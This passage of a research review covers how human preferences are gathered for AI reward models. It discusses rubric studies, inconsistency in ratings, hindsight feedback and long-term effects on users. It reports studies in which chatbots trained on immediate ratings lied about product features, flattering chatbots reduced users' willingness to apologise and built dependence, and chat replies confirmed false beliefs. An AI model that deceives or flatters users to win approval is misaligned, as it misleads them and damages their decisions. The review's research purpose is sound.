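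The dialogue did better than the neural networks on respect and worse on the car. The networks in the table received each car scenario as a list of 26 numbers, which made the task easier. Networks that worked from images reached 67% with the person's own labels and 77% with everyone's, still better than the dialogue. Participants also agreed more about the car than about respect, and eight of the nine considered the number of deaths. Blair and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when people disagree and labels are scarce.

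Labelling took people less time than the dialogue, though. The dialogue lasted about 16 minutes on average for respect and 18 for the car, while labelling all 50 cases took 14 and 12 minutes. At that pace, 30 labels take about eight minutes for respect and seven for the car. For the car, seven minutes of labelling produced a more accurate reward than 18 minutes of dialogue. For respect, the dialogue took about twice as long as labelling but produced a reward 9 points more accurate.

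The gain over the version without reflection may not come from reflection alone. According to the 2024 paper, that version used only what participants had said about the first set of examples, so it also lacked the explanations of unclear cases. According to the 2025 paper, that version included both kinds of example. The two papers report identical accuracies, so they are probably describing the same analysis. If the 2024 description is correct, the additional examples could explain part of the gain.

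Another difficulty is that participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed someone's definition of respect, their earlier explanations described a view they no longer held, and a model using only those explanations would predict their labels less well. Several participants said in interviews that their definition had changed, which resembles the criteria drift in the previous section. Seven of the 21 went back to explain the first examples again. Only one of the nine participants in the car experiment went back, and the gain there was no smaller, so changes of mind probably don't explain the whole gain.

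A fairer test would randomly assign half the participants to a dialogue without guesses or suggestions, but with the same number of examples and amount of time. It should also use newer language models. The 2024 paper names GPT-4 Turbo and the 2025 paper names GPT-3.5, and a current model might learn more from the explanations alone, or from the dialogue.

### Cost, readability and dependence on the outputs

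CoVal participants took a median of about 22 minutes per prompt, and OpenAI paid them $30 for each prompt after the first five. With 17 participants, one rubric requires more than six hours of work and costs about $500. The finished core rubric takes only four yes-or-no checks to apply, but it covers a single prompt. To reward responses to other prompts, a developer would have to collect more criteria or train a model to write them.

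The dialogue takes about a quarter of an hour per person and covers any new case in the same setting. But each person needs a separate dialogue, and a language model has to read the transcript every time it gives a reward. Blair and colleagues warn that this could be too expensive for large-scale training, which can involve millions of steps. They suggest having the language model write a short program to calculate the reward instead, though the program would be less flexible.

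Neither team used its rewards to train an AI system. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on rewards from CoVal could encourage long, checklist-like responses that meet the criteria only superficially.

CoVal's results are easier to inspect than a transcript, because anyone can see which criteria a response met, remove one they disagree with and recalculate the score. A transcript is readable, but it doesn't show how the language model will weigh one remark against another, and a different model might reach a different verdict. In the dialogue, however, people can correct misunderstandings, because the system shows them the criteria it has inferred. Hitzig and colleagues do not report asking participants whether the core rubrics still expressed what they had meant.

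Both methods depend on which outputs people see. One CoVal prompt, about whether people should stop eating beef, had four responses. The first listed considerations on both sides, the second stressed personal freedom, the third defended beef as part of many cultures, and the fourth said people should definitely stop. Most participants ranked one of the first two highest, and many criticised the others for pushing an opinion. People naturally ask for balance after seeing such a set. If all four responses had been balanced, participants might have asked for better evidence or a shorter answer instead.

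In the orchard experiment, the choice of examples depended on a similarity measure that compared the positions of agents, apples and rubbish on the grid. This measure may not match the differences that people care about. A participant's rule might concern whether an agent enters an orchard while the owner is away, but four examples could easily leave out such a case. The system's suggestions are partly meant to fill such gaps. They can also introduce criteria that nobody had in mind, and two participants reported that the suggestions led them to think about respect in ways they hadn't considered.

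## Does showing outputs uncover preferences or create them?

The suggestions in the orchard experiment changed how participants thought about respect, perhaps by helping them notice what they already cared about. Someone can object to littering, for example, without thinking to mention it. But few people have had to decide what respect requires of a computer agent picking apples, so participants may instead have formed a standard on the spot from what they saw on the screen.

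Reward modelling usually assumes that people already have preferences and that a good question reveals them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people also form preferences while they interact with AI systems. If so, a system helps form the preferences that developers then train it to satisfy.

If outputs help people express preferences they already hold, people who see different outputs should arrive at similar criteria, and the same person should give the same answer a week later. If people instead form preferences from what they are shown, their answers should vary with the outputs, the wording and the order. The dietitians' criteria fit both views, since many came from professional knowledge and others converged on features of the outputs.

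Outputs give people information that can change their answers, so a changed answer doesn't prove that someone made it up. A user who learns from a review of their grant application that the budget doesn't add up may want every budget checked from then on. That preference is new, but it follows from the user's existing desire to get the grant.

### How the question changes the answer

In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options to consult. When asked, they put together an answer from whichever considerations seem relevant, and these vary with the question.

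Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that which bet people seem to prefer can depend on how they are asked. For example, one bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people take the safer bet when asked to choose, but many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

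People's valuations can also reverse when the question stays the same. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw two dictionaries together (joint evaluation), while others saw only one (separate evaluation).

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |
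| People who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so participants who saw only one dictionary judged it by the condition of its cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they cared about that more than about its torn cover.

AI outputs also have some qualities that are easy to judge alone, such as a friendly tone, and others that are hard to judge without a comparison, such as completeness. A person who rates a single review of their grant application may not realise that it skipped the budget until they see another review that covers it. People could therefore give more weight to completeness when they compare outputs than when they rate them one at a time, and less weight to tone.

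Joint evaluation seems better informed in the dictionary example, because more entries make a dictionary more useful. But it can exaggerate differences that don't matter in use. Most chatbot users read one response at a time and wouldn't notice that another was slightly livelier. The close agreement between ratings and comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't show whether joint evaluation does this with AI outputs, because annotators could see both responses when they rated each one.

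### Questionnaires and non-attitudes

A more basic problem is that people may answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, and he concluded that many respondents had no opinion and had answered anyway. Later researchers called such answers non-attitudes and suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

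Converse's evidence came from questionnaires, so asking people in general terms does not avoid the problem. A PRISM participant who had never thought about whether an AI system should be creative still had to choose a position on the slider. The answer may also depend on which task comes to mind first. Wording matters too, since someone might strongly agree both that an AI system should avoid giving out dangerous information and that it should not withhold information from adults.

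Showing people an output gives them something definite to react to, which may make it easier to have a view. It also introduces influences such as the other responses on the screen. The weak link in PRISM between participants' stated priorities and their ratings therefore doesn't show whether they constructed the priorities, the ratings, or both.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

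Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements used to train reward models are not genuine preferences. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

The researchers had matched the prompts, but only 65 of the 136 differences came from pairs with identical responses. In the other 71, the person may just have liked one response better. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with an inconsistency rate of 55%. PRISM participants usually rated three or four responses to each opening prompt, which alone yields about 40,000 pairs. If most of the 43,933 pairs are of this kind, the 55% rate mainly shows that people rate different responses differently.

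The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Four more looked like mistakes, such as a rating of 91 for a response that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. One participant rated the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100.

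These 44 pairs do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only pairs with inconsistent ratings. The classification also cannot confirm that people have no views on greetings. The researchers called a case a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine a stable preference about its content, so nearly every greeting was bound to fall into that category.

The greeting may also have appeared beside different alternatives each time. A participant who rates it 100 next to a garbled response and 10 next to a warmer one is behaving like the people who saw both dictionaries. Some of the 44 pairs may come from a single occasion, because in later turns PRISM showed two responses from the same model together. For example, the participant who rated two identical replies about investment advice 100 and 50 may have been looking at both.

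In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a similar request in different words at 0.

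The results vary between pairs of prompts. Large differences occurred in 5% of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24% for the reactor requests. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and participants may not have agreed with those decisions. The first reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms, and people rated it 15 points more harmful than the second on average. Participants were rating prompts, so the results show how wording affects judgements of harm but not how people judge outputs.

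### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of whether the prompt was harmful. In this analysis, they measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across a random set of prompts. They did not use repeated questions, so the result does not necessarily show that unreliable raters decide nearly one case in five.

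Suppose someone rates the harm of three privacy prompts at 20, 50 and 80 because one is harmless, one is doubtful and one asks for help with stalking. Someone else rates all three at 90. The first person tends to get a higher inconsistency score, although they may have read the prompts more carefully. This could help explain why people with low inconsistency scores gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

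The 18.6% figure is uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes among five people. Compared with drawing the five from everyone, drawing them only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine them. Either way, a change in the majority doesn't show that the new majority is better, and the researchers say nobody has yet tested whether filtering people by consistency improves a reward model.

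### How often people repeat a judgement

Asking people the same question again is a more direct test, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small one. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

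People who had called an answer "much better" stuck with that choice in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The sample was small, so the difference could be due to chance. The 68% figure may also make reversals look more common than they were, because a change to "about the same" counted as a disagreement. Still, participants were judging answers to their own questions, so indifference to the subject probably doesn't explain why they changed their minds.

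In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. They did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

The least consistent kidney judgements were about as repeatable as the judgements of AI answers, although the two results look further apart. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions with a probability of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

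Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. A developer should use the later answers if participants had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones if they were just getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

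### Reasons for choices people didn't make

The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps.

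Some people praised the substituted response in detail. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Some of CoVal's criteria may have arisen in the same way.

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of the preference behind a choice, but it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page displayed only one response, so participants had to remember the other, and some explanations still matched the response they had originally chosen. Participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, perhaps because they assumed it was a technical error.

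### Whether better statistics can solve the problem

Developers already expect labellers to make mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer model of those mistakes would be enough. Such a model could estimate how reliable each person is and how difficult each item is, and discount answers accordingly. They accept that these models can represent weak preferences. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, training a reward model on that tendency can be reasonable.

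They reply that different problems need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no view, but should ask a badly worded question again. This doesn't refute the objection, because a statistical model can include a category for people who hold no view. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms was biased in one direction, which standard noise models handle poorly, but this point depends on how well they measured inconsistency.

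But a developer would struggle to fit such a model to ordinary preference data. Suppose people repeat their choice 68% of the time. They might have a weak preference in every comparison and follow it 80% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Or they might have a firm view in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%, which also gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Most answers in the second case would be uninformative, whereas every answer in the first would reflect a preference to some degree.

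Asking a third time would not distinguish these possibilities, because both predict three identical answers in 52% of comparisons. Asking a fourth time would help, because answers should split two-two in 15% of comparisons if people have weak preferences and in 24% if they are tossing coins. Most preference datasets contain only one answer per person for each comparison, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

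When people with no view choose at random, they do limited harm, because their choices cancel out over many people. They do more harm when they follow a cue such as length. Suppose 36% of people have good reason to prefer response A, and the other 64% have no view. If the second group chooses at random, A wins 68% of the comparisons. But if B is longer and 80% of the second group picks the longer response, A wins only 49% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2). The reward model would then score B slightly higher, even though everyone with a view prefers A.

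Wu found signs of a similar effect when training reward models on deliberately damaged data. When Wu reversed half the labels at random, so that they held no information about quality, the smaller model's scores correlated more strongly with length (0.39, up from 0.16). Standard accuracy tests barely detected milder damage. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although reversing 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. A larger model lost half the gap at 33%. Because Wu reversed the labels artificially, these results don't measure how much damage real datasets contain.

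### Help that clarifies and help that steers

If the way of asking affects people's answers, developers can also influence those answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple computer game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move, and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules and then chose between short paths shown in pairs.

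A person could sensibly compare the paths in two ways. They could add up the points along each path, and most reward models for sequences of actions are based on the assumption that people do this. Or they could judge how much worse the driver's decisions were than the best available ones, a quantity called regret.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. On one path it makes two moves towards the goal and scores −2. On the other it makes two moves away, picks up a coin and scores −1. The second path has more points so far, but the vehicle now needs eight more moves, so its final total is at most −1 − 8 + 50 = 41. The first path has no regret and the second has a regret of three. People who judge the decisions would therefore prefer the first path, and a learning algorithm that assumes they count points would conclude that coins are worth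 less than they are.

The researchers tried to move people towards one method or the other without changing the rules of the game. The table shows whether people's choices came closer to the intended method than a control group's did.

| Change | People in each group | Points along the path | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people the method | 10 | Yes | Yes |
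| Teach it in one game, test it in another | 10 | Yes | No clear effect |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not statistically significant |

The small rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each path was likely to lead. People's choices instead moved significantly towards regret. Even researchers who design a question carefully can misjudge how people will understand it.

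Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these changes affect how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. This is reasonable in the game, where the rules define a good result and the researchers could check what an algorithm learned. In most tests, algorithms trained on the adjusted choices found near-optimal routes more often. A letter of condolence has no such rules. If a developer tells labellers to judge it by its warmth and their choices then follow that instruction more closely, this doesn't show that warmth is what they or the recipient would want.

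Some help with judging AI outputs is still easy to defend because it lets users apply a standard they already hold. For example, a user who wants an accurate review of their application may not have time to check the arithmetic, so a developer could add a note that one review got the budget wrong. Ranking the reviews by how encouraging they are is more likely to steer the user, because it suggests a standard they never mentioned. The budget note could also steer them if the developer marks errors of arithmetic but not errors of tone.

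A developer can steer people by choosing which true facts to show them, so even truthful notes can create a preference. A more useful test is to change the notes and see whether people's choices change. If people choose the accurate review whether the note reads "wrong total" or "error in budget", and keep choosing accurate reviews after the notes are removed, the notes probably clarified a preference they already had. If their choices switch whenever the display highlights a different quality, the display is creating the preference.

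### Checks a study can include

Repeated items show how stable people's judgements are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people can't just remember their answers. In a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate would add $250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify people who answer at random but not to rank the others by consistency. Someone who repeats 80% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

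Researchers can also include pairs of identical responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. An attentive person should give such a pair the highest similarity rating or, in a preference study that allows ties, call it a tie.

Rewording a question shows whether people respond to its meaning or to particular words. Both versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" are close enough, but "Is this response accurate and complete?" sets a higher standard than "Is this response accurate?" Giving each version to a different group takes almost no extra work. Giving both to the same person, some days apart, shows more clearly who is sensitive to the wording. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes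 it to mean kind. Both can answer consistently, so repeating or rewording the question won't reveal the difference. Researchers have to interview some participants about what they understood.

Position can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Randomizing where responses appear on the screen keeps one model's responses from always having the favored position. To measure the effect, researchers need to show the same pair to the same person in both orders, as the kidney study did when it shuffled which patient appeared on the left.

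The most direct way to check whether outputs create the criteria is to show different people different outputs. For the CoVal prompt about eating beef, half the participants could see the original responses and half only balanced ones. Both groups would write criteria and then rank a third set of responses that neither had seen. Suppose only the first group lists balance as a criterion. If both groups rank the balanced responses first, the original responses helped the first group state a preference that both groups held. If only the first group does, seeing the original responses changed what people rewarded.

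## Do people still endorse their judgements after living with the results?

The user with the grant application may prefer the flattering review however a developer words the question, and may still prefer it a week later. This preference is stable, but the user can still regret it if the funder rejects the application. Studies that follow people beyond their first rating find that this rating can overstate the value of outputs that are pleasant to read. But researchers have rarely gone back to ask people whether they stand by their earlier judgements, and some people still endorse outputs that have misled them.

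People know whether a joke is funny as soon as they read it, but they need more time to tell whether advice about a quarrel will mend it or whether a review has found the real weakness in an application. When they rate such outputs on first reading, they are predicting the results. They may be wrong about what will happen, for instance because they assume the application's budget adds up, or they may predict events correctly but misjudge how they will feel about them.

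### Decision, experienced and remembered utility

In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished several kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and researchers infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the whole experience to have been. A reward model trained on comparisons estimates decision utility, because its scores come only from choices.

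People can remember an experience as better or worse than it felt at the time. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and three colleagues, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree. When they had to choose a trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

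Suppose the short trial causes pain of 8 out of 10 for a minute, and the long trial adds half a minute at 7. Summed over each second, the pain is 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But people seem to remember an experience roughly as the average of its worst moment and its end, which is 8 for the short trial and 7.5 for the long one. Similarly, someone who had a frustrating month with an AI system may report a good month if it ended on a good day, so waiting until an experience is over doesn't guarantee a better measurement.

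Endorsement after experience is closest to remembered utility but differs from it, because a person can remember a harsh review as unpleasant and still be glad they read it.

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people can usually predict whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strongly, and for how long, it will affect them. If the same is true of AI outputs, people will expect criticism to hurt for longer than it does, and may rate critical outputs too low.

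Asking for reasons can make such forecasts worse. In another 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home from a set of art prints and humorous posters. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Of this group, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the other students. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice. The researchers suggest that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, choose accordingly, and later return to their original taste. A developer who asks people to explain a rating before giving it runs the same risk. CoVal avoids this risk for its rankings because participants gave those first.

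### Ratings after a simulated consequence

Developers can reduce people's mistakes about what will happen by showing them the consequences before asking for a rating. Ratings given this way are called hindsight feedback. Real consequences take time to appear and can harm people, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

Their main example was a shopping chatbot. It could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Training worked as follows:

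1. Output. The customer asked about a requirement, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, and the chatbot answered.
2. Decision. A language model playing the customer bought one of the products or none.
3. Simulated consequence. The language model then learned whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. Judgement. Still playing the customer, it compared two chatbots' service and picked the better one.
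5. Training. The researchers fitted a reward model to 10,000 such choices and trained the chatbot against it. They also tested a method that trains the chatbot on the choices directly.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on judgements made before the consequence was known. They measured the results with a score they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one whose purchase doesn't meet the requirement gets −1. If the purchase meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 gets 0.8.

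When chatbots were trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction and true utility rose together when the training used judgements made with hindsight.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose no television has 8K, but the chatbot says that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. If buying a television with 8K is worth 1 and buying one without it is worth −1, the customer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer would lead to no purchase and a utility of 0, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. Once the customer finds out that the television lacks 8K, the purchase is worth −1, so feedback given then would favour the honest answer.

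The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training still favours honesty. Liang and colleagues stress that the chatbot cannot raise this 30% by talking to the customer, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. But a simulation can be wrong without being manipulated. If it put the chance at 60%, the purchase would be worth 0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for lying.

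### The human study

The judgements used in training came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues also tested two finished chatbots with 200 people. Participants received a requirement for a product, asked the chatbot for information, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

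| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

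The simulated consequence was simple, though. Participants read whether a product had a feature the researchers had told them to want, but they didn't spend their own money or watch the television. Someone who bought one might never notice the resolution, or might find that the remote control annoys them every evening. The simulation corrects a false belief about the product, but it can't show how people's feelings change with use.

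People who bought nothing received no further information, so if the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product, they never found out, and their second rating could not reflect that loss. A grant applicant who gives up on a good proposal after a harsh review is in the same position.

Simulation also becomes harder when consequences are less certain. If the simulated funder complains about the budget, the blunt review would look better, but if the funder complains about a timid tone, the flattering review might. The reward would then depend on which letter the language model happened to write. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the context.

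### Flattering advice

Evidence from real conversations shows a similar gap between what people like and how the output affects them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

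On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The other experiment, with 804 people and imaginary conflicts, found effects in the same direction. *Science* later published an expanded version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

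The 2025 experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from people's reaction to being told they were wrong. The lower willingness to apologise was also only an intention, and some participants may have apologised the next day. Others may have been right not to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues measured everything immediately after the conversation. They then told participants that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance and that it was not a real judgement, but they didn't ask for a second rating. With little extra effort, a second rating would have shown whether people still valued the advice once they knew why the chatbot had agreed with them. The researchers suggest that preferences may shift when flattery becomes visible.

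### Liking and wanting over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer, recruiting 2,028 British adults for a four-week randomised trial with a short conversation every weekday. Each person talked to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers made these versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, which users' requests could not easily override.

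The study tested whether liking (the pleasure people take in something) would diverge from wanting (the urge to have more of it). The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the difference |
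| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Intention to seek AI companionship, at the end | +5.8 | Adjusted for intentions at the start |

Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking AI and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding AI. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the gap between them narrowed by about seven points. A reward model trained to predict first-session ratings would reward warmth almost three times as strongly as one trained on ratings from the twentieth session. Both would still favour warmth, because people continued to rate the relationship-seeking AI higher.

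People's judgements of helpfulness were more stable. They did not find the warmer AI more helpful at the start or after four weeks of use. First ratings may therefore be more reliable for helpfulness than for appeal. But participants were judging how helpful the AI seemed, and the trial found that the warmer versions did not improve emotional or social health.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Another 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more.

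Not all of this is evidence of a problem. End-of-week sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can miss things that are good for them. Participants also rated a new conversation each day and never went back to an old one, so their falling ratings show that they grew used to the AI, not that they rejected their first judgement. At the end, they reported whether the relationship had changed and whether they would miss the AI, and wrote a short reflection, but the researchers don't describe a question about whether participants approved of the change.

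### Users who act on what they read

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations outside experiments, using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could weaken a user's own judgement by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

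The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds.

Some users later wrote in the same conversation about what they had done. In about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me", though the quotation comes from a summary written by a language model and may not be a user's exact words. In another group of about 50, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and most still held them. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money.

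The ratings differ in the same way. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief still received more thumbs up than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values received far fewer, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret.

Asking people again after they have lived with the results would identify messages they regret, but it could miss false beliefs. A person who still thinks that colleagues are spying on them may sincerely endorse the response that said so, and a developer who relied on this later endorsement would reward the response a second time.

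These figures can't show how common regret is. Sharma and colleagues saw one conversation at a time, so the count leaves out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. They also couldn't know how the same users would have rated a different response, and someone who asks for a ready-made message may be pleased simply to get one.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering responses, as users did. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used a standard reward model to select the highest-scoring response from increasingly large samples. This barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The reward model did not favour them as strongly as users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not penalise them either.

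### Asking the same people again

The table shows when each team collected its measurements and whether participants had a chance to revise a judgement.

| Study | Before | During or right after | Later | Question about endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Assigned requirement | Satisfaction after the decision | Second rating and return of the product, after learning the outcome | Indirect |
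| Cheng and colleagues | Description of the conflict | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair, quality, trust, intended reuse | Nothing | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Health, use of AI companions, intentions | Daily ratings and weekly attachment | Health, intentions, beliefs about AI, written reflection | None described |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing | Voluntary thumbs up or down | Remarks in the same conversation | None |

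*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) addresses the question more directly. The researchers had people rate language model responses immediately and again at a follow-up, then subtracted the first rating from the second, so a response that drops from 6 to 4 gets −2. They then interviewed participants about why their ratings had changed.

Some participants saw how useful a response was only after running the model's code or trying out its ideas. Others changed their minds after a related conversation, a message from a colleague or something they read. Checking a response could confirm the first rating, undermine it or leave the person unsure. People who found a problem did not necessarily reject the whole response, which suggests that developers should ask about its parts as well as its overall quality.

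A changed rating doesn't prove that experience caused the change. In the small repeat test described earlier, people reversed or softened about a third of their choices after only three days. To separate the effect of experience from second thoughts, researchers would need to compare people who acted on a response with similar people who only read it. They should also report how much the changes vary, because rises and falls cancel out in an average.

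Other recent studies follow people over time but measure different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Including a neutral group removes a weakness of the 2025 flattery experiments. Each week, the researchers measured whether participants preferred AI to other people as a source of advice. This can show whether people's preference for AI grows, but not whether they wish it didn't.

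*Tailored to you* (2026) studies how personalised models affect people over time. It also summarises an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Since people report acting on this advice, researchers could ask many of them how it turned out.

### Questionnaires and first ratings as predictors

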